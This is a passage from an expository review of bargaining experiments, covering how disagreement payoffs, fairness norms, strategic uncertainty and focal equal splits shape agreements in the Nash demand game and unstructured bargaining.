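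For individual students, the link was much weaker. A student's own last demand as player 1 accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation in what students called fair for that role. Part of this contrast is arithmetic, because taking a group's median removes many personal differences. But it also means that experience changed the typical answer and still left students disagreeing widely. When the experimenters asked whether people ought to "play fair" in such a situation or could use any bargaining power they had, 89 of the 252 students, about 35 per cent, said people ought to play fair.

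Players in a demand game cannot refuse an offer and reply, so the Michigan results do not automatically carry over to the London games. But Zwick and Mak describe a later experiment by Binmore, Joseph Swierzbinski and Chris Tomlinson that used the same kind of training before alternating-offers bargaining. Those players also began with the division they had learned and gradually moved to an equilibrium.

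### Where experience did not displace fairness

Other experimenters found much less evidence of strategic play. Werner Güth and Reinhard Tietz concluded from their experiments that concern for a fair division largely prevents bargainers from exploiting strategic power. Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth, and later Lawrence Kahn and Keith Murnighan, found that changing the rules of alternating-offers games often did not even move agreements in the predicted direction. In their view, bargainers dislike being treated unfairly but do not necessarily try to be fair themselves, and each side looks for the smallest offer that the other will tolerate.

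Rami Zwick took part in a series of experiments that bears more directly on chance breakdown. In a 1990 experiment that Zwick and Mak recount, pairs divided 60 Israeli shekels that lost value at different rates for the two players. When each refusal reduced the money's value by 10 per cent for the first proposer and 50 per cent for the other player, the first proposer should in theory have received 91 per cent of the money. The predicted share was 60 per cent when both lost a third, and 18 per cent when the first proposer was the one losing half. The average final offers were in exactly the opposite order. A model in which the players aim for equal amounts of cash fitted the results well. It can explain the reversal because a player whose money has shrunk faster needs a larger share to end up level. The players showed no sign of learning. Zwick and his co-authors found much the same in 1992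 when they replaced the shrinking money with a probability of breakdown.

Chance breakdown alone is therefore not enough to make people bargain as the theory predicts. Player 2's advantage may have been easier to see in the London design because it was a sum of money that player 2 would actually receive. An advantage that comes from losing value more slowly than the other side is harder to work out, and the weaker player can wipe it out by refusing offers until almost nothing is left for either side.

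In a different set of games, each refusal cost a fixed sum. When one player paid 0.1 shekels per refusal and the other paid 2.5, the low-cost players came to get roughly the extreme shares that theory predicts. Eythan Weg and Zwick then gave the players in a similar $20 game the right to quit and receive nothing. This should have made no difference, because a threat to quit for nothing isn't credible when agreeing would bring any money at all. By the third round of play, low-cost players who moved first got at least 80 per cent of the money in 59 per cent of the games without the right to quit, and in none of the games with it. Players quit in only 4 of 108 games.

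This result is hard to reconcile with the argument that bargainers ignore threats that would hurt the person making them. In the 1989 experiment, a £2 outside option gave player 2 no visible advantage, but those players were already settling near half. An empty threat may have more effect when it protects the person making it from a very unequal division than when it would get them more than half. If so, the 1989 players ignored the £2 at least partly because half the cake already seemed reasonable to them.

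Zwick and Mak call the dispute between strategy and fairness a draw. They suggest that the stronger party usually tries to exploit its advantage, the weaker party resists on grounds of fairness, and the settlement depends on how well the weaker party can resist. They also think people accept advantages a bargainer brings, such as a good outside option, more readily than advantages that come from the rules, such as making the last offer. The 1989 results only partly fit this distinction, since the £4 option raised player 2's share but the £2 option did not.

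The cost of refusing an offer may explain why experience changes behaviour in some games and not in others. Zwick and Xiao-Ping Chen varied this cost for each side in a bargaining game over 50 Hong Kong dollars. Weaker players sometimes refused an offer and then proposed a split that left them worse off than if they had accepted. They did this less often when refusing cost them more, and more often when it cost the stronger player more. They also did it less often as they gained experience, even though the stronger players did not lower their opening demands, so the weaker players were learning to accept unequal offers. Binmore's account requires this kind of learning, but players in the London game with forced breakdown lost little by not learning. A player 1 who turned down £1.62 had a one in ten chance of ending with 20p, but lost nothing on average if play then went as the theory predicts.

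## Randomly drawn disagreement payoffs: Anbarci and Feltovich's first experiment

The London experimenters varied only one player's disagreement payoff, using just two or three values. Their results could show which of two rules was more accurate, but not how much an extra pound of disagreement payoff added to what that player got from bargaining. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, measured this effect in games where, in theory, disagreement payoffs should count in full. People responded only about half as much as predicted.

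Earlier experiments allow rough estimates of responsiveness, which in theory should be 1, and Anbarci and Feltovich collected several in their 2017 paper. Kahn and Murnighan varied five features of an alternating-offers game, each between two values, including the chance of breakdown and the second player's outside option. Payoffs and opening demands moved between 48 and 88 per cent as much as theory predicts, depending on the measure. In 2007, Fischer, Güth and Pull varied only the disagreement payoffs, using eleven different pairs. In their variant of the Nash demand game, each player names an ambitious demand and a fallback demand, and the fallback demands count if the ambitious ones are incompatible. Responsiveness was about 0.71 for the ambitious demands and 0.78 for the fallback ones.

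### The design

In the 2013 experiment, people bargained over sums of £5 and £20 for 40 rounds against changing opponents. They either played the Nash demand game, in which each player made a single demand, or had 90 seconds of unstructured bargaining, in which both players could make and accept proposals freely.

Both disagreement payoffs changed at random from round to round. The favoured player's was between 25 and 45 per cent of the cake (£5 to £9 with £20 to share), and the other player's was between 5 and 25 per cent (£1 to £5). Both players saw both payoffs before they started bargaining.

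The two disagreement payoffs varied independently, so their effects can be measured separately. Fischer and his co-authors had always given one player more when they gave the other less. Suppose a player's disagreement payoff rises from £6 to £7 while the opponent's falls from £4 to £3, and the player ends up with 60p more. Under their design, nobody can tell how much of the 60p comes from the player's own higher payoff and how much from the opponent's lower one. With independent draws, some rounds pair £7 with £1 and others pair £7 with £4, and comparing those rounds isolates the effect of the opponent's payoff. Comparing rounds in which only the player's own payoff differs isolates the other effect, and a regression makes all these comparisons at once.

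Random draws also remove a problem with evidence from real negotiations. Someone with a good alternative job may also be a tough negotiator, so a high wage could result from either. This experiment assigned the stronger position at random, so it didn't depend on how tough a negotiator someone was.

### Why the predicted responsiveness is 1 in both games

In the demand game, any division that uses up the cake and gives both players at least their disagreement payoffs is an equilibrium. No disagreement payoff in this experiment was above 45 per cent of the cake, so an equal split was an equilibrium in every round. To predict a single division, we therefore need a further principle for choosing between equilibria.

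Harsanyi and Selten proposed a criterion called risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is more costly to depart from by mistake. Suppose the cake is £20, the disagreement payoffs are £7 and £3, and neither player is sure whether the other expects split-the-difference (£12 and £8) or an equal split. If the other player expects split-the-difference, a favoured player who demands only £10 loses £2, and an unfavoured player who demands £10 gets £3 instead of £8, losing £5. The product of these losses is 10. If the other player expects an equal split, a favoured player who demands £12 gets £7 instead of £10, losing £3, and an unfavoured player who demands only £8 loses £2. The product is then only 6, so split-the-difference risk-dominates the equal split. It also risk-dominates every other division, because the risk-dominant division in this game is the one that maximises the product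 of the players' gains over their disagreement payoffs, as the Nash solution does.

Unstructured bargaining raises a different difficulty because either player could end the talks before the deadline, which gave both players their disagreement payoffs. These payoffs therefore resemble outside options. If they were only outside options, and a deadlock paid nothing, deal-me-out would predict an equal split in every round. The predicted responsiveness would then be 0, and any response to the disagreement payoffs would exceed it.

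But the players didn't have to leave to collect these payoffs. Two people who refused every proposal for 90 seconds received them automatically, and the cake did not shrink in the meantime, so leaving early earned them nothing extra. In the 1989 London game, by contrast, everything would have shrunk towards nothing if the two players had kept refusing, and player 2 could collect the £2 only by ending the talks. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein define the disagreement point as what the players get if both refuse every offer, and the payoffs in the 2013 experiment fit that definition.

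A simple model of the deadline also gives the split-the-difference result. Suppose the outcome depends only on who makes the last proposal, and each player has an even chance of making it. With disagreement payoffs of £7 and £3, the favoured player could take almost £17 by proposing last, because the other would accept anything above £3. If the other player proposes last, the favoured player gets just over £7. The average is £12, the split-the-difference figure. Real bargainers rarely wait until the last moment to agree, but the example shows why a disagreement payoff can matter even when a threat to leave early is not credible. The right to leave early does not lower the predicted responsiveness below 1.

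### How much the players responded

In the published results, as Anbarci and Feltovich later summarised them, each extra pound of a player's own disagreement payoff raised that player's demand in the demand game by about 20p, and each extra pound of the opponent's lowered it by slightly less. The predicted size of each effect was 50p in both games, so the two effects in the demand game added up to about 40 per cent of the predicted total. In unstructured bargaining, each effect was about 30p, which made the total about 60 per cent of the prediction.

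The table shows the shares of a £20 cake that the rounded published coefficients imply as the gap between the two players' disagreement payoffs grows, assuming an equal split when both payoffs are £5. The favoured player's share is listed first.

| Disagreement payoffs | Split-the-difference | Unstructured bargaining | Demand game |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 / £5 | £10 / £10 | £10 / £10 | £10 / £10 |
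| £7 / £3 | £12 / £8 | £11.20 / £8.80 | £10.80 / £9.20 |
| £9 / £1 | £14 / £6 | £12.40 / £7.60 | £11.60 / £8.40 |

In theory, both players in the last row should gain £5 from agreeing. In the demand game, the player with the £9 disagreement payoff gains £2.60, and the player with the £1 disagreement payoff gains £7.40. The stronger player still ends up with more money, so the disagreement payoffs clearly have some influence, but most of the gain from agreeing goes to the weaker player.

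The two effects were also similar in size. Players considered both their own disagreement payoff and their opponent's, even though the opponent's would have been easy to overlook when they had only one demand to choose.

Comparing the two games helps to settle whether people treated their disagreement payoffs as outside options because they could leave early. If they had, they should have responded less to those payoffs in unstructured bargaining than in the demand game, where nobody can leave and incompatible demands bring the disagreement payoffs at once. Instead, they responded more. Whatever weakened the response was therefore at least as strong in the demand game, where the payoffs could not be mistaken for outside options.

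Pairs also agree less often in the demand game than in unstructured bargaining. In Anbarci and Feltovich's 2017 experiment, which used both games again, the agreement rates were 62 per cent and 80 per cent. With a £20 cake and disagreement payoffs of £7 and £3, failing to agree costs a pair £10, so pairs that fail 38 per cent of the time lose an average of £3.80 a game between them. By comparison, the favoured player in the second row of the table gives up £1.20 by settling for £10.80 instead of £12.

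### Practice, stakes, time and luck

Anbarci and Feltovich found the weak response in both early and late rounds, which suggests it wasn't a beginner's mistake. This is some evidence against Binmore's view that people start with equal division and drop it once they understand where the advantage lies. The players had 40 rounds, four times as much practice as the students in the 1991 London experiment. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the Michigan students who drifted away from equal gains faced the same problem 50 times, whereas Anbarci and Feltovich's players had new disagreement payoffs in every round. An equal split was the only proposal they could reuse each time without doing any arithmetic.

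Small stakes do not seem to explain the under-response either, since it occurred with both cake sizes. With disagreement payoffs in the middle of their ranges, the favoured player's predicted share is only 50p more than half of a £5 cake, but £2 more than half of a £20 cake. The same may not hold for much larger stakes, such as £20,000.

Karagözoğlu and Kocher later tested how a deadline as short as 90 seconds affects bargaining by comparing it with a 10-minute one in a separate experiment. As Anbarci and Feltovich describe it, people agreed on much the same divisions under both deadlines. The deadline mainly affected how often they failed to agree and how often they settled at the last moment.

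Luck is a more plausible explanation. A player who has £9 only because of a random draw may feel no right to exploit it, and the opponent may feel no duty to respect it. Feltovich (2019), in *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?*, tested this by comparing disagreement payoffs that people earned in a tedious task with payoffs they were assigned. An earlier version of that study found that people responded more to earned payoffs, by a small but statistically significant amount. The random draws therefore probably explain only a little of why players responded less than predicted.

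### Risk aversion makes the puzzle worse

Anbarci and Feltovich showed that risk aversion does not push responsiveness below 1 in the two standard cases. It seems an obvious explanation because a cautious person might well settle for less to avoid ending up without a deal.

Under constant absolute risk aversion, where wealth doesn't change how much people dislike a given gamble, the Nash solution depends only on how much each party gains over its disagreement payoff. The parties divide a surplus S according to some fixed rule, which may be unequal, and party 1 receives

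x₁ = d₁ + f(S), where S = M − d₁ − d₂.

If party 1 gets a fraction c of each additional pound of surplus, a one-pound increase in its own disagreement payoff raises the amount it receives by 1 − c pounds, and a one-pound increase in the opponent's lowers it by c pounds. The sizes of these two effects add up to 1 whatever c is. A more risk-averse party gets a smaller share of the surplus, but this total stays the same.

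Constant relative risk aversion, where people judge a gamble by the fraction of their wealth at stake, can raise the total above 1. Suppose both players have logarithmic utility, the best-known case, and treat their bargaining payoffs as their whole wealth. With a £20 cake and disagreement payoffs of £7 and £3, the Nash solution gives the favoured player £12.39. Raising that player's disagreement payoff by £1 increases their share to £12.89, while raising the opponent's by £1 instead reduces it to £11.72. The two changes add up to about £1.17. A larger disagreement payoff makes a person less afraid of failing to agree, which strengthens their position further.

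These results hold for risk dominance in the demand game as well as for the Nash solution. Risk aversion could therefore explain why a particular player gets a small share of the surplus, but not the observed totals of 0.4 and 0.6, which are on the wrong side of the prediction.

### Noisy choice

The theories so far assume that players never make mistakes. Quantal-response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in the 1990s, drops that assumption. Players choose better options more often than worse ones, and they know that their opponents are equally fallible. In the most common version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of λ times its expected payoff. If λ is zero, players choose every option with equal probability. As λ grows, mistakes become rare and play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

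Mistakes could make players less responsive to disagreement payoffs in two ways. A player who picks a demand at random ignores those payoffs, and expecting mistakes from others can change a player's best demand. Suppose a favoured player with a disagreement payoff of £7 expects every opponent to demand either £8 or £10. Demanding £10 guarantees £10. Demanding £12 brings £12 if the opponent demands £8 and £7 if the opponent demands £10, so it is worse on average whenever more than 40 per cent of opponents demand £10. Even a player who never makes mistakes may therefore do best to demand half.

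Anbarci and Feltovich report that the model had "at best, mixed success" in describing their results. One difficulty is that its usual form predicts fewer mistakes when more money is at stake. Suppose λ is 1 per pound, and two demands for shares of a £20 cake have expected payoffs of £9 and £8. A player choosing between them would pick the better one 73 per cent of the time. For the same shares of a £5 cake, the difference is 25p, and the player would pick the better one only 56 per cent of the time. If noise were the main cause of the weak response, one would expect the response to vary with the size of the cake, but it did not vary noticeably. One could instead assume that the noise grows in proportion to the cake, but a model with enough freedom of this kind can fit almost any behaviour in a single game.

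### Dislike of being behind

The explanation that Anbarci and Feltovich found most successful is that people care about the other player's money as well as their own. They first considered a well-known model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In that model, a person who receives x while the other receives y has satisfaction

x − α(y − x) when behind, and x − β(x − y) when ahead.

The penalty α for getting less than the other player is at least as large as the penalty β for getting more. With these preferences, the Nash formula gives a responsiveness of either 0 or 1 when neither disagreement payoff exceeds half the cake.

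For example, if α is 0.5, β is zero and the cake is £20, each pound the favoured player takes beyond £10 lowers the other player's satisfaction by £2: £1 for the lost money and £1 for the £2 wider gap. With disagreement payoffs of £8 and £2, the Nash solution then gives the favoured player £11.75 instead of £13. Raising the favoured player's disagreement payoff by £1 adds 62.5p to that share, and raising the other player's by £1 subtracts 37.5p, so the responsiveness is 1. With disagreement payoffs of £6 and £5, the favoured player's advantage is too small to justify the other's loss, and they split the cake equally. Raising the favoured player's disagreement payoff by £1 doesn't change the split, so the responsiveness is 0.

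This is weaker evidence against the model than it may appear. The same pair responds fully in one round and not at all in another, so their average over many rounds could be 0.4 or 0.6. A mixture of pairs who always split equally and pairs who respond fully would have the same effect. Rejecting the model would require evidence that individual pairs respond partially, which an average coefficient cannot provide.

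Anbarci and Feltovich obtained partial responses directly by squaring the penalty for being behind. A small gap then barely reduces satisfaction, and each further pound reduces it by more than the last. For example, suppose that being behind by g pounds on a £20 cake reduces satisfaction by g²/10, measured in pounds, and that nobody minds being ahead. The following table compares three agreements when the disagreement payoffs are £7 and £3. The gain for the player with the £3 disagreement payoff includes the change in the penalty, which is £1.60 if the players fail to agree.

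| Division | Favoured player's gain | Other player's gain in satisfaction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 / £10 | 3 | 8.6 | 25.8 |
| £11 / £9 | 4 | 7.2 | 28.8 |
| £12 / £8 | 5 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The product is largest at £11 and £9, halfway between an equal split and split-the-difference. Adding £1 to the favoured player's disagreement payoff would raise that player's share by about 42p, and adding £1 to the other player's disagreement payoff would lower the favoured player's share by about 26p. The two effects add up to 68p, not far from the 60p that Anbarci and Feltovich measured in unstructured bargaining.

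The fit is limited evidence for the model, because the penalty can be set to produce almost any responsiveness between 0 and 1. The penalty also has to depend on the gap as a fraction of the cake. If it depended on the square of the gap in pounds, inequality would matter much more with a £20 cake than with a £5 one, and responsiveness would fall as the cake grew.

The difference between the two games is a bigger problem. For any given preferences, risk dominance in the demand game and the Nash solution in unstructured bargaining predict the same division. People who dislike being behind should therefore respond equally in both games, but the measured responsiveness was about 0.4 in the demand game and 0.6 in unstructured bargaining. Having to name a single demand must have weakened the response further, and preferences alone cannot explain why.

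Some evidence also counts against the squared penalty itself. Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2019) tested a model with the opposite shape, in which each further pound behind the other party hurts less than the one before. In their experiment, the disadvantaged party could respond to an impasse by escalating the conflict, which was costly for both sides and had a randomly chosen winner. The disadvantaged party escalated more often when the possible outcomes were riskier, as the model predicted. If each further pound behind had hurt more than the last, they should have avoided such gambles.

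Navarro and Veszteg (2020) place the 2013 article on the social-preferences side of the dispute between strategy and fairness, and Binmore on the other. But by 2017 Anbarci and Feltovich described themselves as agnostic about whether fairness or focal points caused the weak response to disagreement payoffs. The 2013 design could not easily separate the two explanations. Half the cake was always more than either player would get without a deal, so players who cared nothing about inequality could still have agreed to an equal split because it was the obvious choice.

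## Disagreement payoffs worth more than half the cake: Anbarci and Feltovich's second experiment

If people split the cake equally because half is acceptable to both sides, they should respond more to disagreement payoffs when one side would get more from no deal than from half. Anbarci and Feltovich tested this in an experiment for their 2017 paper. In about a quarter of the pairs, one player had dominant bargaining power and would have lost money by agreeing to an equal split. These pairs almost never split the cake equally, and their responsiveness to disagreement payoffs rose towards the predicted value of 1.

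### The design

The 176 players were mostly students at the University of Aberdeen. Half of them played the Nash demand game and half had two minutes of unstructured bargaining, always over £10. Everyone played five games against randomly chosen opponents, for a total of 220 games of each kind.

The players earned their disagreement payoffs just before they bargained. They spent five minutes using an on-screen key to turn "words", or random strings of letters, into numbers. Each correct word added 15p to what the player would get without a deal. A player who encoded 33 words had a disagreement payoff of £4.95. One more word raised it to £5.10, which gave the player dominant bargaining power.

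One player in each pair had a much easier task. That player's words averaged 3.5 or 4.5 letters, depending on the round, while the opponent's averaged 6.5 or 7.5. The experimenters didn't tell players about this difference, so that players would see their payoffs as the result of skill and effort. The unequal tasks made ties rare, which was useful because bargainers in symmetrical positions tend very strongly to split equally. They also allowed one player to earn a disagreement payoff above £5 with little risk that both would. If both had, the pair would have had nothing to gain from agreeing.

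One player had dominant bargaining power in 105 of the 440 games, or 24 per cent, and the two disagreement payoffs never added up to £10. The favoured player's disagreement payoff averaged about £4.30 and the other player's about £2.55. Of the 105 games, 90 came from rounds 5 to 8, when the player with the easier task had the shorter of the two word lengths, so dominant bargaining power depended heavily on the difficulty the experimenters set. Skill at encoding had almost no separate effect on the bargaining. Among players with the same disagreement payoffs, those who had encoded more letters did not demand noticeably more.

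In the other five rounds, players did the task without bargaining and kept 15p per word. In the rounds with bargaining, an extra word should be worth only half as much, since an extra 15p of disagreement payoff should raise a player's share by 7.5p. Anbarci and Feltovich found only weak evidence that people worked less hard in the rounds with bargaining.

### How much the players responded

The table shows the estimated responsiveness in each condition, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

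| | Demand game | Unstructured bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, no dominant power | 0.27 (0.01 to 0.53) | 0.67 (0.40 to 0.94) |
| All pairs, dominant power | 0.70 (0.51 to 0.89) | 0.82 (0.63 to 1.01) |
| Agreements only, no dominant power | 0.25 (0.05 to 0.46) | 0.68 (0.47 to 0.88) |
| Agreements only, dominant power | 0.72 (0.55 to 0.89) | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.02) |

A value of 0.27 means that if a player's disagreement payoff rises by £1 and the opponent's falls by £1, the player demands only 27p more. When a pair failed to agree in unstructured bargaining, Anbarci and Feltovich took each player's demand to be the lowest amount that player had proposed for themselves.

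The largest change was in the demand game, where dominant bargaining power raised responsiveness from 0.27 to 0.70. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Switching from the demand game to unstructured bargaining had a similarly large and reliable effect when neither player had dominant power.

The confidence interval includes 1 only in unstructured bargaining with dominant power, so the data rule out a full response in every other condition. Anbarci and Feltovich knew of no earlier experiment in which people had come close to fully exploiting their bargaining power, but they also warned against reading too much into a failure to reject a prediction. That caution is justified because the interval for all pairs only just reaches 1 and also includes 0.67, the estimate without dominant power. The rise from 0.67 to 0.82 could easily be due to chance,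 although the corresponding rise among agreements is statistically significant. The difference between the two games is not significant when one player has dominant power.

A responsiveness near 1 also does not show that the players were splitting the difference. Deal-me-out predicts the same value when one player has dominant power, because that player's share then rises pound for pound with their own disagreement payoff and does not depend on the opponent's. A player who wants an equal split but won't accept less than their disagreement payoff would therefore appear fully responsive once that payoff passed £5. To tell the two rules apart, we would need the separate effects of a player's own payoff and the opponent's in pairs with a dominant player. Over all pairs in unstructured bargaining, the two effects were similar, at 28p and 33p, but three-quarters of those pairs had no dominant player.

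Deal-me-out cannot explain the results from games in which neither player had dominant power, because it predicts zero responsiveness there. Players in unstructured bargaining clearly took account of disagreement payoffs even when these were too small to make half the cake unacceptable.

As expected, equal splits were much rarer when one player had dominant power. They made up 5 per cent of agreements in the demand game, compared with 54 per cent without dominant power, and 8 per cent in unstructured bargaining, compared with 42 per cent. The few dominant players who still accepted half gave up money by doing so. Such choices had been much more common in Hoffman and Spitzer's earlier face-to-face experiments.

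In both games, about a third of all pairs without dominant power split equally. Equal splits made up a larger share of agreements in the demand game (54 per cent, against 42 per cent in unstructured bargaining) because it produced fewer agreements of other kinds. Players who aim for an unequal division in the demand game have to guess the same one, and even when their demands were compatible, they often left money unclaimed. The average agreement in the demand game gave the favoured player £5.07 and the other £4.40, leaving 53p unclaimed. In unstructured bargaining, the averages were £5.60 and £4.39, leaving only a penny.

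Responsiveness was higher in the last of the five bargaining rounds than in the first, but the evidence that it increased with practice was weak at best. Five rounds may be too few to test Binmore's view that people learn to use their advantage.

### Half as the safe guess

Anbarci and Feltovich attribute the difference between the two games to strategic uncertainty, a player's uncertainty about what the other player will do. This uncertainty is greatest in the demand game, where players must choose without having exchanged any proposals.

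Feltovich and Swierzbinski (2011), in *The role of strategic uncertainty in games*, had already varied this uncertainty directly. In the first version of their demand game, one player had an outside option. In the second, the players could also send each other non-binding messages, and in the third they could also propose and accept binding contracts. Messages help players settle on a division to aim for, and a contract also removes the worry that the other player will act foolishly afterwards. With each step, players wasted less money, opted out less and were less likely to demand too little. Anbarci and Feltovich report that, in that experiment, agreements near an equal split were also more common in the version most like the plain demand game than in the one most like unstructured bargaining.

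Uncertainty does not favour an equal split in every case, though. *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty in the Nash Demand Game* proves that a vanishingly small amount of it can single out the Nash solution instead. The reason is roughly as follows. If a player demands a penny more, they gain a penny when the demands remain compatible. If that penny makes the demands incompatible, they lose their entire gain over their disagreement payoff. At the best demand the two effects balance, so

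gain over disagreement payoff = (chance that the demands are compatible) ÷ (chance that one more penny makes them incompatible),

with the gain measured in pence. If the two players are equally uncertain about each other, the right-hand side is the same for both. Their gains must then be equal too, which is the Nash solution for risk-neutral players. If they are not equally uncertain, the less uncertain player gets the bigger share.

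The proof assumes that players spread their expectations smoothly over the other's possible demands, so that no single demand has a positive probability. But a player who knows how popular equal splits are will expect many opponents to demand exactly £5, and demanding even a penny more would prevent agreement with any of those opponents.

A favoured player may then do best to ask for half, as in the earlier example of a £20 cake and a disagreement payoff of £7. More generally, if some opponents ask for half the cake and the rest ask for their split-the-difference share, half is the better demand for the favoured player (party 1) when the proportion of opponents who ask for half is above

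(d₁ − d₂)/(M − d₁ − d₂),

which is the gap between the disagreement payoffs divided by the surplus. The table gives some values for a £10 cake.

| Disagreement payoffs | Split-the-difference | Half is the better demand if more than this proportion ask for half |
|---|---|---|
| £3 / £2 | £5.50 / £4.50 | 20% |
| £4 / £2 | £6.00 / £4.00 | 50% |
| £4 / £1 | £6.50 / £3.50 | 60% |
| £6 / £1 | £7.50 / £2.50 | Half is never better |

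With the average disagreement payoffs in the Aberdeen demand game, the threshold is 57 per cent. About a third of the pairs without dominant power split equally. If the players in a pair chose independently, roughly 58 per cent of them must have asked for half, since 0.58 × 0.58 is about a third. Many favoured players who asked for half may therefore have been making the most profitable demand, given how other people played, so the weak response in this game need not come from misunderstanding or generosity.

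Asking for more is much less risky in unstructured bargaining than in the demand game. A player whose disagreement payoff is £4, against the opponent's £1, can propose £6.50, be refused and still settle for £5 a minute later, because the cake does not shrink. In the demand game, the same player risks losing £1 for the chance of an extra £1.50 by demanding £6.50 instead of £5.

An equal split still has some influence when people can exchange proposals, however. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes an argument of Schelling's that applies when bargaining has a fixed deadline. Just before the deadline there is no time left to reply, so each player must guess what the other will do without communicating. If both know which division would stand out at that point, they can expect to settle on it and may as well agree on it earlier. This could explain why responsiveness in unstructured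 bargaining was still only 0.67 without dominant power. Two-thirds of those who failed to agree made no proposal in the last 30 seconds, so the players do not seem to have been pressed for time. Schelling's argument could still apply, because it only requires them to foresee the final moment.

### When half stops being acceptable

Anbarci and Feltovich's second proposed mechanism is that an equal split stops attracting players once it is no longer individually rational. The formula above gives the same result, since its threshold exceeds 100 per cent exactly when the favoured player's disagreement payoff exceeds half the cake. That player should then not ask for half even if every opponent does. The opponent can work this out, and so has no reason to ask for half either.

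Without the equal split, the players need something else to aim for. Anbarci and Feltovich suggest an equal division of the surplus, which would make responsiveness 1. But with disagreement payoffs of £6 and £1, the favoured player could get anything from £6 to £9, and a split of £6 and £4 may look as natural to the weaker player as £7.50 and £2.50 does to the stronger one. The players are still uncertain which division to aim for, which may be why responsiveness in the demand game was only 0.70.

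The effects of unstructured bargaining and dominant power overlap. Starting from the demand game without dominant power, switching to unstructured bargaining raised responsiveness by 0.40, and adding dominant power raised it by 0.43. If the two effects had simply added up, responsiveness with both changes would have been 1.10, but it was 0.82. One would expect this overlap if both changes work by weakening the attraction of an even split, since unstructured bargaining has less effect when dominant power has already ruled that split out. The overlap may also just reflect a natural limit on responsiveness near 1.

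As in the 2013 experiment, a dislike of inequality cannot explain the difference between the two games. Anbarci and Feltovich conclude that this dislike is at best part of the explanation, and may matter mainly by leading people to expect an equal split.

Anbarci and Feltovich recount an experiment by Güth, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller which suggests that people are especially drawn to exact equality. One player could demand either 85 per cent of the cake or a single alternative share, and the other could only accept or refuse. Demands for 85 per cent were much less common when the alternative was 50 per cent than when it was 45 or 55. If people simply preferred smaller income gaps, a demand for 55 per cent should have been nearly as attractive as one for 50, and it would have paid the proposer more.

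People's tendency to split equally may also depend on which sum they are asked to divide. Anbarci and Feltovich conjecture that their results would have been quite different if they had paid both players their disagreement payoffs at the start and let them bargain over the remainder. For example, players with disagreement payoffs of £4 and £1 would receive those sums and then divide the other £5. They would probably agree on £2.50 each, for totals of £6.50 and £3.50. That is split-the-difference, with a responsiveness of 1, although the money at stake is the same as before. The only formal difference is that nobody could agree to end up with less than their disagreement payoff.

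Theorists usually treat the two descriptions as equivalent and set the disagreement payoffs to zero for convenience. If the conjecture is right, this simplification changes the behaviour the theory is meant to describe. Anbarci and Feltovich did not test the conjecture, but it fits their finding that people look for an equal division and think first of dividing the whole cake.

### Does it matter whether the payoffs are earned?

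If players in the 2013 experiment responded weakly mainly because their disagreement payoffs were random, earned payoffs should have produced a much stronger response. Among pairs without dominant power, responsiveness in Aberdeen was 0.27 in the demand game and 0.67 in unstructured bargaining, compared with about 0.4 and 0.6 in 2013. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in many other ways, including the number of rounds and the range of payoffs, but it shows no sign that earning the payoffs had a large effect.

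Feltovich made the comparison properly in his 2019 article, with three versions of the bargaining. In the first, disagreement payoffs depended on how well the players did in a task. In the second, the players did the same task, but chance set their payoffs. In the third, chance set the payoffs and the players did no task. He needed the second version because people who have just worked for several minutes may take the bargaining more seriously, whether or not the work affects their payoffs.

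Players responded more to disagreement payoffs they had earned than to payoffs that chance had assigned after the same task. Responsiveness was also often higher with an irrelevant task than with none, but most of those differences were not statistically significant. The effect of earning was small in the 2017 draft of the article. It cannot account for the gap between 0.27 and 1, especially since the 0.27 comes from Aberdeen players who had earned their payoffs.

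Earned payoffs might have a larger effect if people saw them as fully deserved. In Aberdeen, the experimenters decided who got the short words. A player who encoded 35 words and saw an opponent encode 15 may have suspected that the tasks were unequal, and could reasonably feel that part of the advantage was luck.

People may also feel entitled to a larger share because they contributed more to the cake, whether or not they have a better alternative to agreement. Feltovich and Nicholas (2025), in *Contributions, threats, and bargaining*, registered an experiment that separates the effects of contributions and disagreement payoffs. In its baseline version, the player who does better in a task contributes more to the cake, but a coin flip decides which player has the higher disagreement payoff. Suppose the contributions are £6 and £4, which the experimenters double to make a cake of £20. If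 the better performer gets the higher disagreement payoff, the disagreement payoffs are £6 and £4, and split-the-difference gives that player £11. If the other player gets the higher payoff, split-the-difference gives the better performer £9. A player who thinks only about contributions would ask for the same share in both cases.

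## Free bargaining in Paris and Tokyo: which solution fits best

In Aberdeen, splitting the cake equally also split the money equally, so the results could not show whether people preferred equal shares or equal earnings. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, separated these preferences by asking people to divide virtual hens that could be worth twice as much to one player as to the other. The players most often equalised their earnings, and some did so even when one of them would have earned more by walking away. The Nash solution predicted their agreements poorly.

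### The design

The 102 players in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, almost all of them students, ran imaginary chicken farms. In each round, two players had five minutes to divide 150 hens. They could chat, make and withdraw proposals, or quit. A hen laid one or two eggs, depending on the farm, and each egg earned a euro cent in Paris or a yen in Tokyo (one "unit" below). If the players did not agree, each received a fixed number of hens, between 30 and 90. In some rounds, one farm also paid a tax of about two-thirds on income above a limit. Both players saw all the figures for both farms, and an on-screen calculator showed how much each would earn from any division.

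In each of the 12 rounds, or treatments, participants had a new partner and faced a different combination of these features. The rounds followed the same order in every session, though two of the Tokyo sessions stopped after ten.

Players received the same hens whether they quit or ran out of time, so these were true disagreement payoffs, as in Anbarci and Feltovich's 2013 experiment. The strategic case for deal-me-out therefore does not apply. About 86 per cent of pairs reached an agreement. Results were similar in the two cities, so the figures below combine them unless a city is named.

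### Seven conditions on an agreement

Theorists usually define a bargaining solution by the conditions, or axioms, that it satisfies. Navarro and Veszteg tested seven of them.

| Axiom | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong efficiency | No other division would give one party more without giving the other less | Supported: 99% of agreements used all 150 hens |
| Symmetry | Parties in identical positions get the same | Supported: 94 of 105 pairs took equal numbers of hens |
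| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing options that the parties would not have chosen changes nothing | Supported |
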